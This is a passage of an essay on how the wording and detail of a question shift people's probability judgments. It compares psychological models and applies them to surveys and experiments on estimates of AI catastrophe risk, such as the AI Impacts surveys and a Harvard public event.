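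This result need not contradict the finding that parts sum to more than the whole, because the tasks differ. The physicians and search planners produced their own figures for the parts, and the researchers added them up. Here the researchers supplied the figures, and participants had to combine them or notice the total. Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that the small numbers make the outcome seem unlikely.

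*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* tests a simpler explanation, that some people miss the total or combine the numbers incorrectly. Averaging the seven percentages, for example, gives only about 8%. In most of the original experiments, the effect was strongest among the lowest answers. In the flea experiment, most people in both groups answered near 58%, but a minority of those who saw seven percentages answered far lower.

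In the first new experiment, 192 people judged the flea infection and then explained their answers. Of those who had seen one percentage, 84% mentioned the 58% total, compared with 61% of those who had seen seven. The effect was large among people who didn't mention the total (1.17 standard deviations) and close to zero among those who did (0.10). This is suggestive, but people wrote their explanations after answering, so some may have been justifying a low answer they had reached in another way.

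The researchers therefore changed the task in three further experiments with about 400 people each. The effect was 0.70 standard deviations with the original materials and 0.23 with a pie chart. It disappeared when people first worked out what share of a town owned a car by adding up the shares for each make. The experiments were run separately, a few days apart, so the comparison between them wasn't fully randomised.

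Two later experiments did randomise the help, and it was less effective. In one, people read either that a vitamin deficiency harms the immune system in 96% of people, or 21 separate percentages, between 2% and 8%, that summed to 96%. Those who read the separate percentages were not told the total, and only eight of them could later give it exactly. The effect was 1.39 standard deviations without a pie chart and 0.87 with one. The other experiment had two causes, with probabilities of 46% and 40%. The effect was 0.85 standard deviations without practice and 0.37 when people practised adding first. Two numbers are easy to add, so difficulty with arithmetic seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

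Some people may also have estimated the risk from a specific flea instead of the overall risk. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers asked separately how likely people were to get the infection from a specific flea and from any type of flea. The seven percentages strongly lowered the first answer but not the second. If a disaster report gives a small probability for each cause, some readers may mistake one of those numbers for the total risk. Stating the total clearly should help, although some people in the flea experiment missed the stated total.

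### The dam or the water main

For example, a resident of the port from the earlier examples who reads "a flood" thinks only of the river and judges the probability at 5%, with support of 2 for a flood and 38 for "no flood". Suppose the resident knows that the dam upstream has cracks but hasn't thought of it as a cause of flooding. A dam failure has support of 4 once someone mentions it. A burst water main, which seems unlikely to flood a whole square, has support of only 0.5.

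Each unpacked description in the table names one of these causes and adds "or another cause", so it covers the same event as "a flood". In the middle column, the named cause replaces the one the resident would have thought of. In the last column, the resident adds the two together, as in the original version of support theory.

| Description | Thinks of the named cause instead of the river | Thinks of both and adds them |
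|---|---|---|
| A flood | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| A flood from a dam failure or another cause | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| A flood from a burst water main or another cause | 1.3% | 6.2% |

Both accounts predict that the judged probability will rise when the question names the dam, because the dam is a strong possibility and the resident had overlooked it. They differ on the water main. The results for horses, asthma and the flu suggest that naming it would lower the judged probability, though probably by less than in the middle column, since few people would forget the river completely.

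Naming the river instead should make little difference to the resident's probability estimate, because the resident was already thinking of it. The estimate may even fall slightly if the longer description makes the flood sound complicated.

Giving a probability for each cause could reverse the effect of naming the dam. Suppose engineers put the total risk of a flood at 10% and report it as 2% for each of five causes, one of which is the dam. A resident who adds the figures will answer 10%, but one who averages them or uses only the figure for the dam will answer 2%, which is below the original 5%.

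The question's wording also matters. "The dam cracks and the river floods the square" is easy to follow, but a paragraph about pore pressure and spillway gates may make the same failure seem harder to bring about, and so less likely, unless it also convinces the resident that the dam could fail.

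## Which mental process produces these effects?

Support theory describes how people turn support into a probability, but not how they arrive at the support. Researchers have since proposed several more detailed processes. Nearly all of them can explain why separately judged parts sum to more than the whole, so that result can't show which is right. Testing how judgments change when researchers distract people or reword a question about one event is more useful.

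### Comparing only what comes to mind

A doctor judging whether a patient has bronchitis must weigh it against asthma, emphysema and other illnesses that nobody has listed. In HyGene, a model that Rick Thomas, Michael Dougherty and colleagues proposed in 2008, the symptoms remind the doctor of similar past cases, which suggest possible diagnoses. The strongest candidates enter working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. The doctor compares bronchitis only with those diagnoses, so every illness left out makes bronchitis seem more likely.

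Suppose a menu has eight equally popular dishes, and a waiter estimates the chance that a customer will order each one next. If the waiter compares each dish with the other seven, each gets a 1/8 chance and the estimates sum to 100%. If the waiter compares each dish with only four others, each gets 1/5 and the sum is 160%. With only two others, each gets 1/3 and the sum is 267%. Anything that takes up working memory should therefore make subadditivity worse, because it leaves room for fewer alternatives.

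Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, tested this with an imaginary diner. In their first experiment, 167 people saw what four regular customers ordered on 50 days, each from a separate menu of eight dishes. They then judged how likely each customer was to order each dish, while trying to remember between one and eight letters. The probabilities for a menu added up to 262% on average when people had one letter to remember and 272% when they had eight. The effect of the number of letters was statistically significant but small.

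In a second experiment, which used a more demanding distraction, 73 students pressed keys in response to musical tones while making their judgments. The totals averaged 177% when the tones followed a predictable order and 192% when the order was random. These figures leave out two of the eight dishes, so they aren't comparable with those from the first experiment. People with more working memory also tend to give lower totals, but that could be because they know more about probability. Distracting people doesn't change what they know, so these experiments are better evidence that limited attention itself contributes to the effect.

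In the third experiment, 101 students did the tapping task while learning the orders and made their judgments later without distraction. Students given the harder version of the task recalled fewer dishes and gave higher totals. The difference in totals disappeared once the researchers controlled for the number of dishes recalled. This fits the idea that people compare only what they can recall, but HyGene had predicted the opposite. In its simulations, careful learning strengthened memory of the dish being judged more than memory of its competitors, so careful learners should have given the higher totals. Sprenger and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch has been hard to fix.

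The evidence therefore supports limited recall in general better than it supports HyGene. Even the role of recall is less certain than the effect of distraction, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign how many dishes people remembered. Students distracted while learning may have recalled fewer dishes and also remembered those less clearly.

Limited recall can explain why listing the causes of a flood raises its judged probability, since the list reminds people of causes they hadn't thought of. It can't explain why naming asthma and the flu lowers the judged probability of a natural death, because reminders would only add to the causes people were already considering.

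### Starting from equal shares

Partition dependence may have influenced the doctors' answers about abdominal pain. It could arise because people who know little about a set of possibilities begin by treating them as equally likely. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, call this starting point the ignorance prior, and argue that the wording of a question can change it even when the event is the same. When asked whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, people tend to think of two cases, that it will or that it won't, which suggests a probability of 1/2. When asked whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven days, which suggests 1/7.

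They gave 94 people three questions of this kind. The proportion of answers that matched equal shares among all the days, teams or companies involved was 19% when the wording suggested two cases and 49% when it suggested the full set. Another question was whether the warmest day of the week would be a weekday. Thinking of seven days suggests 5/7, which is more than the 1/2 suggested by two cases, and the average answer rose from 61% to 72% with the seven-day wording. So that wording raises or lowers the answer depending on how many of the seven days are included in the event, rather than simply making people more cautious.

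Wording also mattered when people had some relevant information. After people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, their median estimate of the probability that she would get an offer was 40% under the two-case wording and 23% under the other wording.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found the same tendency towards equal shares when people give a probability for every event on a list, a common procedure in risk analysis. Letting people express uncertainty doesn't seem to remove it. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports partition dependence even when people give a lower and an upper figure, which would allow someone who knows nothing about next week's weather to say that the probability for Sunday is between 0% and 100%.

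The most recent test, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025), repeated four of the five original studies with 603 Americans and found weaker effects. Wording still changed the answers about the hottest day, a women's lacrosse title, weekdays and the job applicant. It had no consistent effect when people judged whether IBM's share price would rise more than those of the other 29 companies in the Dow Jones index, or when they chose between $10 for certain and $50 if it did. The original evidence on choices was also weak. In 2003, 23% of people took a similar bet under the two-case wording and 11% under the other wording, a difference that was only just significant in a one-sided test.

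Starting with an equal share of the probability for each possible case can explain much of the subadditivity in separate judgments. If a researcher asks about five causes of a flood one at a time, people consider two cases for each cause, that it will produce a flood or that it won't. They then start from 1/2 five times, a total of 250%, and have to adjust a long way down.

The equal-shares account can also explain why an estimate rises when one question lists the causes. "A flood" suggests two cases, flood or no flood, while "a flood from a river, a storm surge, a dam failure or another cause" may suggest five, four of them floods, so the starting point for a flood moves from 50% to 80%. But this shift depends only on the number of cases listed. Naming tarantulas and naming horses each add one case, so the account can't explain why only naming horses lowered the estimate that a child hates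 some types of pets.

### Misremembering at random

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people do follow probability theory, but with an unreliable memory. The resulting random errors don't cancel out in an average for rare events, because an estimate near zero has far more room to be too high than too low.

Suppose someone estimates a probability by counting remembered instances. A share P of the episodes in memory contain the event. The person misreads each episode with probability d, either missing an event that happened or counting one that didn't. The count then includes 1 − d of the episodes with the event and d of the episodes without it:

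average estimate = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

For example, a disaster might have happened in 10 of 1,000 remembered years, so P is 1%. If d is 5%, then on average the person correctly counts 9.5 of the 10 disaster years and wrongly counts 49.5 of the 990 others. The total is 59 years, which gives an estimate of 5.9%.

Now suppose the disaster has n possible causes that don't overlap, and the person judges them separately. Their true probabilities sum to P, but every judgment brings its own set of errors:

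sum of the parts = (1 − 2d)P + nd

The estimates for the parts add up to (n − 1)d more than the estimate for the whole. With five causes, they sum to 0.9% + 25% = 25.9%, which is 20 points more than the 5.9% for the whole.

The excess in percentage points doesn't depend on how likely the disaster is, so it is proportionally largest for rare events. In the table, d is always 5% and the number of causes is always five.

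| True probability | Estimate for the whole | Sum of five parts | Ratio of sum to whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 25.1% | 4.9 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 25.9% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 14% | 34% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |

The estimate for the whole is itself distorted. A 1% risk appears almost six times as large as it is, while people judge a 50% risk correctly on average. The first two rows show that people would barely distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100, much as people in the experiment on chemical plants couldn't tell which were safer.

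The errors cancel for an event and its complement, so the two estimates sum to 100%. This agrees with medical students' estimates of a patient's chances of surviving and of dying in hospital, which totaled 99%.

Costello and Watts tested the idea using judgments about Irish weather. In one experiment, 83 people judged how likely a random day was to be cloudy, to be cold, to be both and to be at least one of the two, and did the same for 11 other pairs. Under probability theory, the first two probabilities must add up to the same total as the last two. Each sum contains two estimates, so the effects of random error should cancel when one sum is subtracted from the other. The sums differed by an average of only 0.66 points, even though people made a conjunction error in 49% of cases.

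A second experiment, with 66 people, measured the excess directly. In probability theory, the probabilities of "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" sum to the probability of "cold". With these two parts, the expected excess in people's judgments is d, and it averaged 26.5 points across nine such pairs. With three parts, such as "cold and windy", "cold and not windy" and "windy and not cold", the sum should exceed the probability of "cold or windy" by 2d. The average excess was 48.7 points, close to double the two-part average.

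This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But the cancellation was less exact in the second experiment. The check used in the first experiment gave −3.9 points, and another check that should also have given zero gave +3.8. Costello and Watts report an average of −0.01 across both sets of values, but their model predicts zero for each set separately.

A larger problem is that the values of d implied by the data are too high to fit the low estimates people often give. The weather results imply that people misread about a quarter of their memories. At that rate, even an event that had never happened would get an average estimate of 25%. In another study, physicians judged four outcomes for a heart attack patient that together covered every possibility. The model's total is then 1 + (n − 2)d, so the observed total of 164% implies that d was 32%. No average should have been below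 32%, yet the physicians' averages were 14% for dying in hospital and 26% for dying within the following year. Even the lower end of the confidence interval for the total implies a d of 17%, which is still above the 14% estimate.

The error rate may be much lower for rare events, or people may not judge them by counting. Costello and Watts allow that conscious reasoning sometimes overrides the count. A person who has never heard of a dam failing in their country can reason that a failure must be very unlikely.

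Random error is another possible explanation for the diner results. A total of 262% for eight dishes implies a d of 27%, close to the figure from the weather experiment. If remembering eight letters raised d to 28.6%, the total would rise to the 272% that people gave. Distraction during learning could also leave more errors in memory, which would explain the high totals in the third experiment that HyGene failed to predict. So those experiments don't show whether distracted people compare fewer dishes or make more mistakes.

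### What random error leaves unexplained

The random-error model doesn't by itself explain why estimates change when a question is reworded. "A flood" and "a flood from a river, a storm surge or another cause" apply to exactly the same remembered years. Costello and Watts assume the same error rate for every kind of event, so the average estimates for the two wordings should be equal.

Two results don't fit the alternative explanation that longer descriptions cause more errors. Errors would move the average towards 50%, raising estimates for rare events and lowering them for likely ones, but they couldn't push it past 50% as long as people read most episodes correctly. Naming horses lowered the average from 56% to 45%. An equally long description naming tarantulas had almost no effect, although it should have caused about as many errors.

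The model has a similar problem with detailed disaster stories. By chance, one person might rate a flood caused by an earthquake as more likely than a flood of any kind, but the average over many people should be no higher for the narrower event if the error rate is the same for both. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) reviews a 1984 study in which the average probability was 26% for Linda being a bank teller and 36% for her being a feminist and a bank teller. It was 83% for her being a feminist and 60% for her being a feminist or a bank teller. The check that came out near zero for the weather gives 83 + 26 − 36 − 60 = 13 points here.

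The two results may differ because of what people were judging. People in Ireland can draw on memories of thousands of days of weather, but nobody has a similar set of memories of people like Linda, so they probably judge her by resemblance. People judging an unprecedented disaster also have no past cases to count.

Random error is also harder to separate from equal shares than it first appears. The formula for the average estimate can be rewritten:

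(1 − 2d)P + d = (1 − 2d)P + 2d × ½

With d at 5%, this is the same as giving 90% of the weight to one's own estimate and 10% to an even chance. A person with a perfect memory who starts from 1/2 and adjusts too little would therefore give the same average answers to separate yes-or-no questions. We can't distinguish the two accounts by adding up such answers, however many people take part. We can do so by rewording the question, because only the equal-shares account predicts that the wording will change people's answers about whether Sunday will be the hottest day. Ding and Feldman found such a difference again in 2025, so random error can't be the whole explanation.

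### Sampling one possibility after another

In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman propose a model in which listing examples of a category can raise or lower its judged probability. In the model, people consider one possibility after another and judge the category's probability by the share of steps they spend on its members. At each step another possibility comes up, and the person moves to it if it is more probable than the current one. If it is less probable, the person moves with a chance equal to its probability divided by the current one's, and otherwise stays. Statisticians use the same procedure, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, for problems with too many possibilities to list.

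After enough steps, the shares match the probabilities implied by what the person knows. But people stop early, so their estimates depend on where they start, and they start with whatever the question names.

Suppose an engineer is investigating a flooded square. Given the evidence, the probability that the river caused the flood is 60%. The probability is 1% for a tsunami and 13% each for a dam failure, a burst water main and blocked drains. The engineer has to judge the probability that the cause was natural, and the correct answer is 61%. After the river, each of the other four causes is equally likely to come to mind next.

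When asked about "the river or another natural cause", the engineer starts with the river. If the dam comes up next, the chance of moving to it is 13/60, or about 22%. The chance is the same for the water main and the drains, so the engineer has about a 16% chance of leaving the natural causes at the first step. When asked about "a tsunami or another natural cause", the engineer starts with the tsunami and always moves, because every other possibility is more probable. Three of those four possibilities are not natural, so the chance of leaving the natural causes is 75%. An engineer who stops after a few steps will give a lower answer to the second question, though both questions cover the same causes.

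In the first experiment, 59 people imagined that a friend could see a scene and had named one object in it, such as a pillow. They had 20 seconds to judge the probability that the scene also contained, for example, an object beginning with A. Across all the scenes, listing typical objects in the question, such as an armchair, an apple and an alarm clock, raised the average estimate compared with listing none, while listing atypical ones, such as an arch, an airplane and artichokes, lowered it.

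Typical examples raised the estimates here but had little effect in the studies of pets and diseases. This may be because, in the model, naming a case changes estimates only if people wouldn't soon have thought of it on their own. Most people can think of a pet that a child might hate, but it is harder to search a room for things that begin with A.

The model also matched the size of the effects, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers chose two of its settings (six hidden objects and 230 steps) to fit the answers from their first two experiments. The directions of the effects are a better test because they don't depend on that fitting, although other researchers had already shown that atypical examples lower estimates.

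The sampling model predicts that both the rise and the fall will shrink when people have longer to think, because the starting point matters less after more steps. Dougherty and Hunter found earlier that subadditivity shrinks with time, but HyGene can also explain that result. HyGene produces no fall, so a fall that shrank with time would favour sampling. Dasgupta and colleagues describe their own results on time pressure and distraction as only partly confirming the sampling model.

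They also have to assume that people use the same series of steps for both sides of a question, so that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 100%. In the random-error model, the 100% sum follows from the formula.

### Quantum probability

Busemeyer and colleagues change the rules of probability instead of adding limits on memory. They use the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain depends on quantum physics. Ordinary probability theory describes all events using one common set of possibilities, so "homicide" is the same event as "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" and must have the same probability. Quantum probability does not require a common set. Thinking about who the killer was may change how a person sees the homicide, so the two descriptions can have different probabilities.

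The difference between them can be positive or negative, so the model can fit both lists that raise an estimate and lists that lower it. This flexibility is also a weakness, because the model would fit almost any result unless something other than the judgments determines the sign and size of the difference.

Question order is a better test of the model, because order can matter in quantum probability. Busemeyer and colleagues cite evidence that conjunction errors are larger when people judge the combined event before its parts. But other accounts could also explain this. For example, people who have just given "bank teller" a low probability may remember it and keep their answer for "feminist bank teller" below it.

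### Which accounts can hold together?

The table compares the predictions for judging parts separately and for adding a list to a single question. It omits the quantum model, which can accommodate an effect in either direction.

| Account | Parts judged separately | List of typical cases | List of atypical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited recall | Sum too high | Higher or no change | Higher or no change |
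| Equal shares | Sum too high | Higher | Higher |
| Random error | Sum too high by (n − 1)d | No change | No change |
| Sampling | Sum too high | Higher or no change | Lower |
| Usual result | Sum too high | Higher or no change | Lower |

Sampling fits the lists best, but the other processes may also contribute. A resident of a port could think of only a few causes of a flood, misremember how often they have happened, and then settle on a figure too close to 50%. Limited recall and sampling affect which causes the resident considers, while random error and equal shares affect the number the resident then gives. The accounts conflict only where one excludes the others, as when Costello and Watts conclude that random error alone produced the conjunction errors in their experiments.

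If several processes are at work, they probably matter to different degrees in different tasks. When a resident judges each cause separately, random error and the pull towards 50% can raise the total with every question, even if the resident has thought of every cause. They can affect only one judgment when a single question lists the causes. This could be why the search planners' separate figures for the exits summed to far more than their figure for the whole, while thinking about those exits raised their next judgment of the whole only slightly.

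An experiment could estimate how much each process contributes by asking about floods in a town whose records participants have studied. Some participants would judge the probability of a flood from each cause separately, and others would answer a single question about floods that named either a common cause or a rare one. Everyone would answer twice, some days apart. If random error is the main reason the separate judgments add up to too much, participants whose answers change most should have the highest totals. If the pull towards equal shares matters more, totals should be high even among participants who give the same answers both times. A difference between answers to the question naming the common cause and the one naming the rare cause would be evidence for sampling, especially if it shrank when participants had more time.

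## Do detailed descriptions of AI catastrophe raise the figures people give?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this directly by randomly giving people a plain or a detailed description of the same AI catastrophe and asking for its probability. In such an experiment, one group might judge "human extinction caused by AI", and another "human extinction caused by AI through loss of control, an engineered disease, a war or any other route". A third could read a vivid account that suggests no new route.

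The figures that well-known people give for "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, don't show whether detailed descriptions raise estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean literal human extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore give very different figures.

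Comparisons between surveys have a similar problem. In 2021 Rob Bensinger asked people working on long-term AI risk about two specific causes of catastrophe: too little technical safety research, and AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. He didn't ask about the overall risk, so an overall estimate to compare with his results has to come from a different group of people, who may have been less worried.

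The best available evidence comes from surveys that randomly assigned some researchers a general question and others a narrower one. These surveys test for the kind of error people made about the earthquake and the flood, not for an unpacking effect. Other studies asked for people's views after they had read or heard something alarming, so they don't separate the effect of the description from the effect of new arguments.

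### Loss of control and AI in general

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2022 it asked some of them about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One random subset gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this, and another gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would. The second question is narrower, because AI could also destroy humanity while people still controlled it, for example if someone used it to design a virus.

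AI Impacts repeated both questions in 2023 and added a version of the general one with a time limit.

| Cause named in the question | Year | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
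| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In both years, the narrower event got a higher median and mean. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives two possible explanations. One is noise, since different people answered each question. The other is the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge something likely because it fits a familiar picture, as Linda fits the picture of a feminist. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, suggested that the medians might differ only because the middle answer was close to the divide between answers of 5% and 10%.

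Rounding exaggerates the gap between the medians. Many people answer 5% or 10% and few choose 7%, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. In 2023 the share of people answering 10% or more ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three questions. The highest share, about 340 of the 661 people, must belong to the loss-of-control question, because only that question had a median of 10%. If ten of those 340 had answered 5% instead, all three medians would have been 5%.

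The means are less sensitive to rounding and show a smaller difference. The mean for loss of control was 1.3 times the mean for AI in general in 2022 and 1.2 times in 2023. The ratio for the earthquake flood was 1.4, but that is a ratio of geometric means.

Chance alone could explain the 2022 result. Based on the published standard deviations, a gap of 4.8 points or more between the means would arise by chance about 8% of the time. In the larger 2023 sample, the gap was 3.2 points, which would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Combining the two years gives a gap of about 3.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 5.6. An experiment would need about 740 people per question to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, so the 2022 survey was unlikely to give a clear answer.

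The question with a time limit is also longer and narrower than the general question, but it adds no cause. Its mean was 1.8 points lower than the general one, as it should be if some people expect the catastrophe to take more than a century, though this difference could be due to chance. The mean for loss of control was 5 points higher than the mean with the time limit, a difference too large for chance to explain well. So a longer question doesn't automatically get a higher answer. The rise appeared when the question named a cause, as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's disaster questions.

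As with the earthquake flood, the error is larger than the gap if respondents saw other ways for AI to cause extinction, and they probably did. In 2023, 73% of researchers thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. If respondents attributed half the extinction risk from AI to loss of control, their mean estimate for that half should have been about 8%, not 19.4%.

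### Did the researchers answer the question they read?

As with the question about Poland, some people may have judged how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred, in this case extinction if humans can't control advanced AI. If one person in ten read the question this way and answered 50% on average, and everyone else averaged 16%, the overall mean would be the observed 19.4%. The same misreading would hardly affect the general question, because almost everyone expects AI to advance.

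The wording could also act as a hint, because "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can sound as if the inability were already a fact, much as the word "smashed" suggests that a car was going fast. "Future AI advances" is more neutral, and may also remind people of benefits such as new medicines. An experimenter could reduce both problems by asking how likely it is that humans will lose control of AI and that this will cause extinction. If the gap remained, that would strengthen the explanation that people find a catastrophe easier to believe when it has a cause.

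The surveys' headline result doesn't depend on whether detailed descriptions raise the figures, because it uses the lowest of the medians. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that if the median is at least 5% for a risk within 100 years, and at least 5% for a more specific version of it, researchers as a whole must put the general risk at 5% or more. The same reasoning, applied to the 10% median for loss of control, implies that the general risk is at least 10%, but the researchers who judged the general risk gave it a median of 5%. Anyone who quotes the 10% as researchers' estimate of the risk from AI is using the answer to the question that named a cause.

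Even the general question is partly unpacked, because it names extinction and then adds "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts acknowledges that it's unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the two phrases may bring different causes to mind. None of the groups judged extinction alone, so we can't tell from the surveys whether the added words raised the figure. If they did, part of the rise would be correct, because disempowerment without extinction is an additional outcome.

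### Five outcomes and the pull towards equal shares

Everyone who took these surveys also got a question that listed the risk as one of five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents were asked to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divided 100% among the five outcomes.

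A person who started from equal shares would give each of the five outcomes 20%. In 2022 the means were 24% for extremely good, 26% for good on balance, 18% for neutral, 17% for bad on balance and 14% for extremely bad. These means look fairly even, which is only weak evidence of a pull towards equal shares, because five people who were each certain of a different outcome would also produce a mean of 20% for each. A quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome 0%, so any pull towards 20% must have been weak or absent for them.

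The 2023 figures are more suggestive. The worst of the five outcomes, "extremely bad", got a mean of 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances. The first figure should probably have been higher, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment, and respondents were asked to assume that very capable AI would exist. The 16.2% could reasonably be higher only if people saw a substantial risk of less capable AI destroying humanity first.

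This could be because people start from an equal share for each option, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 20% for a list of five. If everyone believed the risk was 5.5%, but gave that belief 76% of the weight and the starting point 24%, the average answer would be 16.2% to the yes-or-no question and 9% to the list, matching both means.

The medians rule out such a uniform pull. If everyone gave 24% of the weight to an even chance, nobody could answer the yes-or-no question with less than 12%, yet at least half answered 5% or less. A minority could still have raised the mean by answering 50% because they had no idea. The 2022 means of 15.7% and 14% also fit badly, since they imply a weight of only about 6% on the starting point, though only 149 people answered the general question that year.

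The gap in 2023 may have other causes. The extinction question came at the end of the survey, after people had considered other questions about AI's effects. The words "e.g. human extinction" may also have made people interpret "extremely bad" too narrowly. Some respondents mentioned other terrible outcomes in written comments, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers often worry more about those than about extinction. If so, naming extinction may have lowered the figure for "extremely bad", just as naming horses lowered the figure for pets a child might hate. A version of the list without the example would test this.

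Researchers' forecasts of when AI will match human workers depend even more on the form of the question. In 2023, some respondents estimated the probability that machines would outperform people at every task within a fixed number of years, and others estimated how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. In 2016, respondents also gave much later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. These results concern the timing of progress, but they make it harder to argue that AI researchers are too expert to be affected by a question's wording.

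### An hour of argument at Harvard

A reworded question gives people no new evidence, except perhaps as a hint, but a talk can give them reasons to change their minds. They are not making a mistake if they raise their estimates because the arguments are sound.

The clearest example of a talk changing estimates is an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. The survey used AI Impacts' general question, with the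 added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, a ratio of 1.13. This is close to the ratio of 1.16 for the search planners who judged "outside" again after thinking about the hunter's exits.

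People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more. The mean rose by 12 points among those who had heard a little about the arguments and by 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount, but by only 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher answer afterwards, and two gave a lower one. We would expect this pattern if the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. We would also expect it if the talk simply made a catastrophe easier to picture, because people who had read a lot about AI risk could probably picture one already.

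There was no control group, so some of the rise may have had nothing to do with the talk's content. People who have just heard a speaker warn about extinction may feel they ought to give a higher figure, even anonymously. The audience was also unusual. Its mean estimate before the talk was about three times that of the AI researchers, and its members had all chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

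If hearing these arguments permanently raised estimates, people who had already heard a lot about them should have started with higher figures, but prior familiarity wasn't significantly correlated with estimates before the event. The effect of a talk may wear off, or people who knew little about AI risk may have attended only if they were already worried. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, those who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as the whole group. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, though they may have thought about it because they were worried.

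### Alarming articles and ordinary failures

Another experiment separates style from content more carefully. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people articles about language models or recommendation systems, each edited into two versions with the same information. One version described the systems in human terms. For example, it mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

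Before and after reading these articles, 718 people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether safety testing works, and related topics. With the results for both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures gave evidence that the human terms made little or no difference. The other measure, about whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

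A separate group of 97 people read the researchers' "Doomsday" packet, which contained extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, and the evidence for both changes was very strong. The result for loss of control, the topic closest to an AI catastrophe, was inconclusive. The group was small, and the statements about loss of control differed before and after the reading, so the study could easily have missed a modest change.

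Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content may matter more than its style. Their results support this for human terms, but those terms don't add causes or cases to a description, so we can learn little about unpacking from the experiment. The Doomsday articles did add causes, but they also added facts and arguments. Nobody read a plain summary of the same content, and nobody gave a probability. An agreement scale can show that people became more worried, but not whether their estimates would rise from 5% to 6% or to 30%.

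A study of everyday AI failures comes closer to varying the amount of detail. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed each of 960 Americans one of 24 situations involving a fictional chatbot. In one, a person cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks the chatbot for recipes. Half the participants saw only the situation. The rest also read what went wrong, in this case that a recipe included a cereal containing nuts.

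The two groups answered different questions, so comparing their ratings is not a clear test of whether describing a failure makes it seem more likely. People who saw only the situation thought of something that could go wrong and judged how likely that was. The others judged how likely the described failure, "or something similar", was to happen in the real world. A difference between their ratings could come from the failures they had in mind rather than from how much detail they had read. Each of the 48 combinations of situation and format also had only about 20 people.

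The study also found that people tended to name the same harmful consequences whether or not they had read about the failure. They didn't need a description to know that nuts are dangerous to someone with an allergy, for example. If listing possibilities raises a judged probability mainly by bringing up ones people had overlooked, describing such obvious failures should have little effect. An AI catastrophe is less familiar, so people may overlook more of the ways it could happen.

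Li and colleagues also note that their participants judged most of the failures and harms likely, whereas participants in an earlier study that asked about risks in general terms judged most of those risks unlikely. They suggest that a story makes a risk feel more real. That may be right, but the studies asked different people about different risks, and a chatbot inventing a fact is much more common than many of the harms on a general list.

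### Three detailed futures

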